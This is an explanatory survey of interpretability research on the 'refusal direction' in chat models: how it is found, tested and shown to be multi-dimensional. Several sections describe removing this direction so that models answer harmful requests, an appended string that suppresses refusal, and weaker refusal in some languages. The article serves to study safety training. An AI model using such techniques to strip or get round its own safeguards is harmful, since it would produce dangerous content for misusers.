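# The refusal direction in language models and when refusals trigger

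## How a chat model reads, writes and learns to refuse

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users' messages and to refuse some of them. Most refusals come at the start of a reply. For example, a user asks for something dangerous, and the reply opens with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A few come after the model has begun to comply, and these are called mid-generation refusals. For example, a user asks for a long story about a burglar who leaves retirement for one more job. The model writes four paragraphs in which the burglar meets an old partner, watches a house for a week and forces the back door. The fifth paragraph reads, "I'm sorry, but I can't continue this story." The user has typed nothing since the request, which raises the question of what changed between the first paragraph and the fifth.

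Part of the answer follows from how such models work. The rest requires measurements from inside them. Most of those measurements come from open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger commercial models may differ, and outsiders cannot look inside them to check.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It writes one token at a time. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software adds one of them to the end of the text, and the process repeats. The software can pick the most probable token every time, which researchers call greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, as chat products usually do. Random drawing matters a little in the burglar example.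 If "I'm sorry" has a one in a thousand chance of starting a paragraph, a few users will get it and most will not, even though they all sent the same request.

The probabilities come out of a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, worked with 13 chat models that have between 18 and 80 layers each. At every token position the model keeps a list of numbers, thousands of entries long, which starts as a fixed code for the token (its embedding). Each layer reads the list and adds something to it. The running list is the residual stream, and its contents at one layer for one token are an activation. Write xᵢ for the activation of token i as it enters a layer. Leaving aside details such as normalisation, the layer does this:

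yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ for the next layer = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

Attention compares token i with each token up to and including i, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their information to position i. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the information at position i alone. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities.

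Both steps add to the list without overwriting it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the residual stream at any layer therefore equals the original embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have written since. If a layer a third of the way up adds a certain pattern when a request looks dangerous, later layers can still read that pattern unless something in between has cancelled it.

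### The causal rule

The attention step for token i uses only x₁ to xᵢ, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, and later text can't change them. According to the *Transformers documentation* from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, software can therefore store attention's intermediate results for each token and reuse them instead of recomputing them.

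In the burglar example, the activations over the user's request are, number for number, the same after four paragraphs as they were before the first. If the model now treats the exchange as harmful and did not before, that new judgement has to appear at tokens the model has written since. ("Judgement" means only something measurable in the activations.)

That leaves two possibilities, because each new token depends on both the request and the story so far. The story may contain something that the request did not, which the model detects as it writes. Or the request may have carried a signal of harmfulness from the start that was too weak to stop the first sentence but takes effect later, when the surrounding text is different. An experimenter can begin to tell these apart by taking one reading over the prompt and one at each token of the reply, then plotting the readings against generation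 depth, the number of tokens the model has written so far.

### The chat template

A chat model receives a conversation as one unbroken sequence of tokens. All causal language models, with or without chat training, continue such a sequence, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*. To show who is speaking, software wraps each message in a fixed pattern called the chat template. The table below uses the template of Alibaba's Qwen chat models, one of several that Arditi and colleagues list. The request is "Tell a burglar story", and each word counts as one token.

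| Position | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens a turn | user header |
| 2 | "user" | user header |
| 3 | line break | user header |
| 4 | "Tell" | instruction |
| 5 | "a" | instruction |
| 6 | "burglar" | instruction |
| 7 | "story" | **last token of the instruction** |
| 8 | marker that closes a turn | **assistant header** |
| 9 | line break | **assistant header** |
| 10 | marker that opens a turn | **assistant header** |
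| 11 | "assistant" | **assistant header** |
| 12 | line break | **assistant header**, last token of the prompt |
| 13 | "The", or perhaps "I" | **first reply token** |

Position 7 is the earliest place where an activation can reflect the whole request. The five header tokens after it are the same for every user, so they add no information about the request. At position 12 the model predicts the token at position 13, so it already assigns a probability to starting an ordinary refusal. Arditi and colleagues use this for a quick test in which they run the model on the prompt alone and add up the probabilities of the few tokens with which that model tends to open a refusal. For Google's Gemma models they need only one token, the "I" of "I cannot". The measure is rough, since a helpful reply can also start with "I", but on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma it separated harmful from harmless requests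 before the model had written anything.

The header seems to affect refusal as well as mark a boundary. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last instruction token with activations at the last header token. In their own summary of the work, the researchers explain that they chose these positions because chat models refused harmful requests much less in tests that left out the header tokens. They infer that refusal, at least in some cases, forms over the header. The inference is plausible, but this test supports it only weakly, because removing the header also puts the model in a format that its chat training did not use, which may weaken other trained habits too.

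The header appears once per reply. By the fifth paragraph of the burglar story, it is hundreds of tokens back, and no similar marker separates the fourth paragraph from the apology.

### Directions, projections and probes

An activation contains thousands of numbers, which are hard to interpret by looking at them, so researchers search for directions that may correspond to concepts. A direction is a vector with as many numbers as an activation, scaled to length 1. Researchers commonly find one by difference in means, subtracting the average activation of one set of texts from that of another.

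An example with two-entry vectors shows how to calculate a projection. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the projection of an activation on it is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The activation (3, 4) has the projection 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For (5, 0) the projection is 3, and for (−4, 3) it is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. All three activations have length 5, so their projections differ only because they point in different directions. If (0.6, 0.8) were the refusal direction, 5, 3 and 0 would be the refusal signal at three tokens. A signal of 3 means little without a comparison with harmless texts at the same layer and position.

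Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both lists, so it depends only on the angle between them. In the example it is 1, 0.6 and 0. Researchers use it mostly to compare directions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the harmfulness and refusal directions of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, have a cosine similarity of 0.16, which is an angle of about 81 degrees. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so the overlap is real but small. With so little overlap, an activation can have a strong harmfulness signal and no refusal signal. For example, if refusal is (1, 0) and harmfulness is (0.16, 0.99), the activation (0, 5) has a harmfulness signal of 4.95 and a refusal signal of 0.

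All this assumes that a concept lies along a straight line in activation space. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation. It has worked for many concepts, but no single direction captures some well-documented representations.

A probe is a simple classifier that finds similar information through training. The researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, and trains the probe to predict the label. A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a cutoff. Suppose the harmful texts have activations (4, 1) and (5, 2), and the harmless ones have (1, 4) and (2, 5). The weights (1, −1) give totals of 3, 3, −3 and −3, so the probe can classify any text with a total above zero as harmful. Together, the weights form a direction.

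How well a reading sorts texts doesn't depend on its angle to another direction. In GPT-OSS, the average harmfulness readings of harmful and harmless texts are about five standard deviations apart. If the readings in both groups follow bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the averages misclassifies fewer than one text in a hundred.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

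A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers this a main limitation of the method. The researcher fits the probe after the model has been trained for its own task, so the probe can succeed even if the information doesn't affect the model's output.

The studies that Belinkov reviews give mixed evidence on whether a language model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. In one, researchers used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that it relied on that information. In another, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations and found that some properties that probes could read very well mattered little for the model's word prediction.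 Barez and colleagues caution that when a removal changes nothing, this does not prove that the information was unused, because the model may also hold it elsewhere.

A chat model's activations could thus contain a clear harmfulness signal throughout a four-paragraph burglary story without the signal affecting the next word. A probe would still flag the text, which is enough for a monitoring system because it only has to detect harmful content. To explain refusal, researchers also need to know whether the signal affects the model's replies. They test this by adding a direction to the activations (steering) or removing it (directional ablation) and checking whether the replies change.

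### How training teaches refusal

Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues text of any kind. Developers then train the model to refuse through fine-tuning on examples, preference training, or both.

In fine-tuning, each example pairs a harmful request with a safe reply. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, write the standard objective as a sum over the tokens of the safe reply. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, based on the request and the earlier reply tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this sum. An opening "Sorry" adds 4.6 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.01, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

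In preference training, people or another model compare two whole replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. For a harmful request, the preferred reply is generally a refusal. Of the models Arditi and colleagues studied, the Qwen and Yi families are classed as aligned by fine-tuning, and Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 as aligned by preference optimisation.

The example replies tend to look alike. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divide a typical reply into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They searched a widely used public safety data set for stock refusal phrases and found that 1,922 of its 2,163 replies (89%) begin with a refusal statement followed by a rationale. This is only one data set, and the companies behind the big chat models do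 not publish theirs. Yuan and colleagues describe the same pattern in safety data more generally and call it refusal position bias.

Kim and Kim also tested what a model learns from the stock phrase. They fine-tuned base models on 256 harmful requests whose replies contained only rationales, except for the roughly 51 requests containing a particular word, such as "kill" or "shoot". Replies to those requests also included a refusal statement. The resulting models complied less often with harmless questions containing that word, while their answers to other harmless questions changed little. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. A burglary story contains many such words, but Kim and Kim placed theirs in the user's request, not in the model's own text.

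In training data of this kind, "Sorry" nearly always comes right after the assistant header. Hardly any example complies for four paragraphs and then refuses, so fine-tuning gives the model almost no direct training in the kind of reply that ended the burglar's story.

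## The refusal direction and the experiments that found it

If training ties refusal to the assistant header, a model's activations there should differ between requests it will refuse and requests it will answer. Arditi and colleagues measured that difference, turned it into a direction, and tested whether refusals depended on it.

### From two averages to a direction

The researchers started with two sets of instructions. The harmful set came from public collections for testing safety training and included requests for help with phishing and breaking into a building. The harmless set came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks, such as describing two benefits of going to college. The researchers used 128 instructions from each set to find directions and another 32 from each to choose among those directions.

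They ran the model on every instruction and recorded its activations over the header. For one layer and one header position, write μ for the average activation over the 128 harmful instructions and ν for the average over the 128 harmless ones. The difference in means is

r = μ − ν

and dividing r by its length gives a unit direction, r̂. Suppose μ is (3, 1) and ν is (1, 1). Then r is (2, 0), which has length 2, so r̂ is (1, 0). The second entry cancels because it has the same average in both sets. In a real model, averaging cancels much of what varies from one instruction to the next, such as topic and phrasing.

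Averaging can't cancel anything that differs consistently between the two sets. These models refuse nearly all the harmful instructions and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so harm and refusal are strongly correlated in the data, and r could reflect either.

Each combination of a layer and a header position gives one candidate r. Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 32 layers and five header tokens, which makes 160 candidates. Qwen 72B has 80 layers and 400 candidates.

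To choose one, the researchers removed and added each candidate and estimated how likely the model was to open with a refusal, using the 32 spare instructions from each set. They picked the candidate whose removal made refusal openings least likely on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. On harmless instructions, adding the candidate had to make a refusal opening more likely than not, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. The candidate also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output might only represent a word such as "I".

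In nine of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the last header token. Its layer ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way up the model. In Llama 3 8B, removing the direction cut the typical probability of a refusal opening on the spare harmful instructions to about 0.006%, and adding it raised the probability on the spare harmless ones to more than 99.9%. In Llama 3 70B, adding the direction only just met the condition, with a probability of about 53%, so the evidence is stronger for some models than for others.

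### The two tests

The first test is directional ablation. It replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here x · r̂ is the refusal signal. Multiplying it by r̂ gives the part of x that lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts that part. With r̂ = (1, 0), the activation (2.5, 4) has a refusal signal of 2.5, and ablation turns it into (2.5, 4) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The second coordinate keeps its value of 4 and any information it carries. Arditi and colleagues did this in every layer and at every token, including the tokens of the reply, so that no later layer could add the direction back.

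The second test is steering. It replaces x with

x′ = x + α r̂

where α sets the strength. They set α to the length of r, which is 2 in the example, so the harmless average (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), exactly the harmful average. They did this at every token but only in the layer that the direction came from.

Steering with a negative α also reduces refusals about as well as ablation does, but it is a less precise test because it changes the model's behavior on harmless requests more. In the example, subtracting 2 turns the harmless average into (−1, 1), a value that ordinary requests may never produce. On Llama 3 8B, the researchers measured how well the altered model predicted the unaltered model's replies to harmless instructions. The average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability) was 0.195 with no change, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

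*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) includes a control for the possibility that removing any direction would damage a model enough to stop refusals. Removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen 3 8B and 14B. It did make the smallest model in the study, with 1.7 billion parameters, more compliant, so the control is less reassuring for very small models.

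### What happened to the refusals

For the main experiment, Arditi and colleagues used 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, malware and physical harm. They tested steering on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They had used none of these instructions to find or choose the direction. The models used greedy decoding and wrote at most 512 tokens per reply.

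The researchers scored each reply twice. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains any of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, classifies the reply as safe. The scores don't always match. When the researchers asked an altered Llama 3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. In another case, a model wrote a stock refusal phrase and then gave the harmful answer.

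The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions without intervention. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals. For Llama 3 8B, the average refusal score dropped from 0.95 to 0.01, and the average safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

Adding the refusal direction had the opposite effect and made the model refuse harmless requests. Asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally gave a list that began with flexibility and strength. With the direction added, it declined to describe the benefits because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list verbs in the present continuous, saying that this would be illegal and unethical. Both refusals gave reasons that would fit a dangerous request but were irrelevant to what was asked.

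Two checks suggest that the direction is fairly specific to refusal. First, Llama 3 8B could still write out a standard refusal sentence on request after the researchers ablated the direction, so ablation does more than stop a model from producing phrases like "I cannot". Second, removing the direction lowered Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 79.9 to 79.8. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where every model did somewhat worse. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, where a model's caution may help it answer correctly.

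### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues call the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". It is necessary in the sense that removing it nearly stops refusals, and sufficient in that adding it makes the models refuse requests that give them no reason to. Both claims are about interventions on these models with short, single requests. The researchers describe their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

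Even within these models, the claim that the direction is "necessary" for refusal needs some qualification. Llama 2's default system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, tells it to avoid harmful content. With the direction removed and no system prompt, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of 159 harmful requests from another benchmark. Adding the default prompt reduced this to 23%, so something other than the direction must have kept most of the remaining replies safe. Qwen 7B answered between 75% and 79% of the requests harmfully with or without a system prompt, and giving it Llama 2's prompt made little difference.

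The tests don't show whether the direction represents the decision to refuse or an earlier judgement, such as "this is dangerous", that leads to refusal. Gemma's response calling yoga dangerous fits the second reading. Measurements on four base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse, fit it too. Their activations already pointed along the chat model's refusal direction for harmful instructions, and much less so for harmless ones. Fine-tuning seems to connect refusal to a distinction already present in the base model. Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

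The tests also don't show when the signal matters. Ablation removes the direction from the request, the header and the reply at once, so the result would be the same whether refusal depended on the signal at the header or at the twentieth token of the reply. The refusal score doesn't show when a refusal starts either, because it checks for stock phrases anywhere in the text. A burglar story that ran for four paragraphs and then stopped with an apology would count the same as a refusal in the first line.

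Some evidence also comes from models with unaltered activations. Arditi and colleagues studied one string of text that usually stops the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen from refusing when it is added after a harmful request. The string lowered the refusal signal at the end of the prompt almost to the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) that normally write most strongly to the refusal direction gave less weight to the harmful request and more to the added string. The experiment covered only one string and one small model, but it shows how a refusal signal can weaken when the model attends to other text, even though the harmful words remain in the prompt.

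### Other languages and other designs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the harmful and harmless instructions into 13 other languages and tested 572 harmful prompts in each. Removing the direction they had found with English prompts greatly increased compliance in every language, which suggests that the direction doesn't merely encode English habits such as opening with "I'm sorry". They also found separate directions using German, Chinese and Thai prompts and tested them on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Removing any one of these raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai restored refusals, and for Gemma 2 9B it reduced compliance to zero in most languages.

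Yoruba was the exception. Even without intervention, Gemma complied with 57% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of those in Yoruba. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma lowered its compliance in Yoruba only to 28%.

Models refuse less reliably in some languages than in others, even though Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions for different languages are roughly parallel. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in the model's representations outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two clusters are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. Harmful prompts that the model answered fell between the two clusters. The score is an imperfect guide to refusal, since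 Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although the model's refusals are far weaker in Yoruba. Still, the results suggest that a model with a working refusal direction can fail to refuse a harmful request because its representation of that request isn't distinct enough from those of harmless ones.

The basic result also holds for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found a working refusal direction in three such models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Subtracting it led the models to answer 65% to 95% of harmful requests. They then looked for directions in the output of individual experts, and the best single expert reproduced 78% of the effect on average. Many of the largest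 commercial models use this design, so the result is relevant to them, but confirming it would require a test on one of them.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons other than danger. A user may ask for a translation and forget to attach the text, or ask a text-only model to sing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used difference in means to find a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of request. For each kind, they compared 32 prompts that call for non-compliance with 32 harmless ones. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

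The eleven directions found on Gemma differed substantially, though they should have been nearly identical if refusal had only one direction. Most pairs had cosine similarities well below 1, typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech were close, at 0.92, but those for incomplete requests and for a test of over-refusal were almost at right angles, at −0.06. Chance in the choice of prompts doesn't explain these differences, because new sets of 32 prompts of the same kind produced directions with average similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

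The table gives their results for Gemma. The second column compares each direction with the one for general safety. For the third, the researchers steered Gemma along the row's direction on 25 harmful prompts and had another language model classify the reasons Gemma gave. For the last, they took 47 prompts of each kind that Gemma normally refuses and removed a single direction derived from safety prompts.

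| Kind of request | Similarity to general safety | Most common reason when steered | Still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | safety (100%) | 11% |
| Crimes and civil wrongs | 0.73 | safety (88%) | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | safety (72%) | 0% |
| Safety concerns, from another data set | 0.66 | safety (56%) | 15% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | safety (100%) | 0% |
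| Test of over-refusal | 0.63 | safety (60%) | 4% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | safety (100%) | 6% |
| Ambiguous | 0.31 | inability (92%) | 45% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | inability (100%) | 45% |
| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | inability (100%) | 45% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | unclear request (76%) | 34% |

The requests fall into two groups. The first seven concern safety or content rules, and the last four are requests the model can't carry out or make sense of. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in the first group but left a third to a half of those in the second.

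Steering along the eleven directions, however, had similar effects. Joad and colleagues assembled 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model handled half of each correctly, and steered along each direction at several strengths. With every direction, increasing the strength eventually made the model refuse more prompts of both kinds. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 98% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that all eleven directions act like a single control, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

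The eleven directions differ somewhat more than "nearly the same" suggests. At the highest strength, Gemma refused almost everything whichever direction was used, which left little room for differences to show. At a medium strength, it refused 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts, but over-refusal ranged from 38% for three of the directions to 82% for the professional advice direction. This is partly because the same strength has more effect along some directions than others. But even at settings where Gemma refused exactly 98% of harmful prompts, over-refusal varied from 65% to 88%. The safer conclusion is that none of the eleven directions gave near-complete refusal of harmful prompts without a large amount of over-refusal.

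Steering most clearly changed the explanation the models gave for refusing. The researchers asked steered models how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the model replied that an AI is not capable of stealing. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it claimed not to understand the question, even though the question was clear. When steered along the direction for professional advice, it added that it was not a lawyer. The pattern is clearest in Gemma. Llama and Qwen most often gave safety reasons instead when steered along the "treats the model as a person" direction.

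### Why adding transfers better than removing

Adding any of the eleven directions causes refusals of many kinds, but removing a single direction has a narrower effect. On Gemma, removing a direction that came from only one kind of request stopped at most 14% of refusals across a mixed pool of harmful prompts, and usually under 4%. Joad and colleagues report that removing a direction built from all eleven kinds stopped 70% to 87%, depending on the model.

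Their detailed results make that last figure look less solid. The 70% to 87% are the best scores among several ways of selecting prompts, and the figure for Qwen comes from a curated set of safety prompts, not a mixture of all eleven kinds. Simple mixtures of three prompts per kind stopped 35% to 46% of refusals on average over five random draws. Two directions from differently chosen prompts in the same safety data set stopped 2% and 76% of Gemma's refusals, so the choice of prompts can matter greatly. Mixed directions do generalise better than most single-kind ones, but the effect of ablation is much less predictable than the high similarities between repeated draws suggest.

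A small example shows how adding and removing a direction can have different effects. Suppose activations have three entries, which represent a general push towards refusal, a signal that the request is dangerous, and a signal that it is unclear. Before scaling to length 1, let the direction for dangerous requests be (1, 1, 0) and the one for unclear requests be (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues typically found. Adding either direction raises the first entry by the same amount, so both cause refusal, while the second or third entry determines the reason.

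Ablating the "dangerous" direction from an activation that leads to an "unclear" refusal, (1, 0, 1), gives (0.5, −0.5, 1). Half the general push remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Ablating the average of the two directions, (1, 0.5, 0.5), instead gives (0, −0.5, 0.5), which has no general push left. Averaging across many kinds of refusal strengthens what they share relative to what is specific to each. This may be why Arditi and colleagues, who used several collections of varied harmful requests, found a direction whose removal worked so broadly.

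### Shared and specific features

The calculation assumes that different kinds of refusal share a component. Joad and colleagues looked for such a component with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. Features are often easier to interpret than whole activations because a single feature may respond mainly to one kind of input, such as requests to transcribe audio.

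Gemma's dictionary had 16,384 features per layer. For each kind of request, the researchers recorded how often each feature was active just before the reply, both on prompts the model refused and on harmless prompts it answered. A feature's score is the first frequency minus the second, so a feature active on 80% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.7.

Adding the average direction of the ten highest-scoring features to the activations raised refusal and over-refusal together, much as the original difference-in-means directions had. Random features had a far weaker and less regular effect. Combinations of the high-scoring features also accounted for most of the original directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

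The researchers listed the 1,000 best features for each of the eleven kinds of refusal and compared the lists to see how much they shared. They describe a small core of features common to all eleven and a longer tail of features that occur in only one or a few lists. The tail includes features for harassment, predictions of exact future dates, and requests to translate into unsupported forms. Steering along a whole direction affects the core and some of the tail together, which would explain why the refusal rate responds in much the same way while the wording changes.

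The size of the core is uncertain, and the reported count deserves little weight. The researchers count 878 to 893 shared features, depending on the layer, which is about 5% of the dictionary. But in their own pairwise comparisons, some lists have only 731 to 787 features in common, and the number shared by all eleven lists can't exceed the number shared by any two. The lists may also contain many features that barely distinguish refusals from answers, since each list has 1,000 features and ten were enough for steering. That would inflate the overlap. A shared core is still the most natural reading, since every pair of lists overlaps by at least 73%.

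Some shared features also seem to have no single meaning. The researchers used a language model to help label each feature by the prompts that activated it most. One feature responded to requests for malware and people's private details in the crime data, and to requests to transcribe attached media in the unsupported-task data. It may represent something like "decline this", or mix several signals that the dictionary did not separate.

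### Regions of refusal directions

Difference in means finds one direction for each pair of prompt sets, so it can't show how many directions would work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them directly. They kept the model fixed and adjusted a random direction step by step until adding it caused refusals of harmless requests, while removing it stopped refusals of harmful ones and left answers to harmless ones unchanged. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the directions they found stopped refusals about as well as those from difference in means and did less damage to the models' other behavior. TruthfulQA scores, for example, dropped 40% less on average.

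They then searched for cone-shaped regions in which every direction has these effects. A two-dimensional cone contains every direction that can be made by adding non-negative amounts of two basic directions at right angles. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by picking 256 directions from it at random and removing them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked badly, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit levelled off at four dimensions.

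A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five separate mechanisms, because later layers can link directions that are at right angles and so don't overlap within a single layer. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. Removing either one weakened the signal along the other in later layers. Two such directions may be different places to interrupt the same process.

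They therefore set a stricter test, under which two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged in every layer. Several refusal directions came close to meeting this standard, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once stopped more refusals, and removing four stopped more than removing the single direction found by difference in means. This is the best evidence that refusal doesn't depend on only one process, because if all the directions interrupted the same process, removing several should have had little more effect than removing one.

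The search has a weakness that the researchers partly acknowledge. They optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced by removing or adding the difference-in-means direction. Such a search might miss quite different mechanisms. It might also find directions that affect refusal when an experimenter intervenes but play no part in normal refusals. The researchers tested the second possibility for one of the independent directions and found that changing the wording of a request could lower the signal along it, so that direction at least responds to ordinary input.

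*Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, an informal research update on models of about 9 billion parameters, also reports two almost perpendicular directions that control refusal for two categories of harm. One of the directions is tied more closely to vocabulary than to the type of harm. The update notes that this difference in geometry does not prove a difference in cause.

### One control, many causes

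Most of these findings fit together if many different judgements raise a shared component that largely determines whether the model refuses. A model might register that a request is dangerous, that it lacks an attachment or that it requires a physical body. Each judgement would have its own features and so its own direction, but adding any of these directions would also raise the shared component. If experimenters removed a direction that mainly reflects one judgement, the other judgements could still raise the shared component.

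*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports this account for refusals that come from safety training, but not for other refusals. The study measures how many dimensions are needed to reliably cause a behaviour by addition and suppress it by ablation. One dimension is enough for safety refusals, and several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions are not reliably enough. This agrees with the table above, where removing a safety direction left many refusals of ambiguous or impossible requests in place.

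"One control" is therefore a good approximation for safety refusals in small and medium-sized open models, though the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B are a reason not to take it literally. The approximation is much weaker for refusals in general, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more parameters.

Many causes can activate the refusal direction, which matters for the burglar story. A request for fiction may do little to push a model towards refusal, but a detailed description of how to force a door, once the model has written it, could activate the same direction for a different reason. The experiments that found the refusal direction can't confirm this, because they measured the model before it wrote the first word of its reply.

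## Judging harm and deciding to refuse as separate signals

The experiments of Arditi and colleagues did not settle whether the refusal direction represents harm, refusal, or both. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by studying cases where chat models answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, which happens even when the requests are plainly worded. In those cases, separate signals for harm and refusal should differ. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

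### Four cases at two positions

The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the header. The header adds no information about the request, so any difference between the two readings comes from further processing.

At each position, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, of harmless requests that it answered, which gave the centres of two clusters. To classify an exception, they compared its activation's cosine similarity to each centre. For example, suppose the centre is (4, 1) for refused harmful requests and (1, 4) for answered harmless ones. An activation of (3, 2) has a similarity of 0.94 to the first centre and 0.74 to the second. The first is higher by 0.20, so the activation belongs with the refused harmful requests.

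| Request | Response | Closest cluster at the last instruction token | Closest cluster at the last header token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refused | refused harmful | refused harmful |
| Harmless | answered | answered harmless | answered harmless |
| Harmful | answered | **refused harmful** | **answered harmless** |
| Harmless | refused | **answered harmless** | **refused harmful** |

Only the exceptions in the bottom two rows can show what the clusters represent, because harm and refusal go together in the top two. At the last instruction token, these exceptions cluster with equally harmful requests, regardless of how the model responds, but at the last header token they cluster with requests that received the same response.

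Zhao and colleagues point out that the header result could also arise because the model misjudges these requests. If it mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would answer it, and the activation would fall in the harmless cluster even if the clusters were based entirely on judged harm. Clusters alone can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

### The reply inversion test

The researchers used difference in means to compute a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last header token. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the directions by counting refusals. They needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different responses.

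Zhao and colleagues added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pairing, in which a model agrees to harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. The table shows their examples of typical results.

| Request | Normal answer | Intervention | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | add the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" |
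| Make a cake | "No" | add the refusal direction | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | subtract the harmfulness direction | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | add the refusal direction | "No" |

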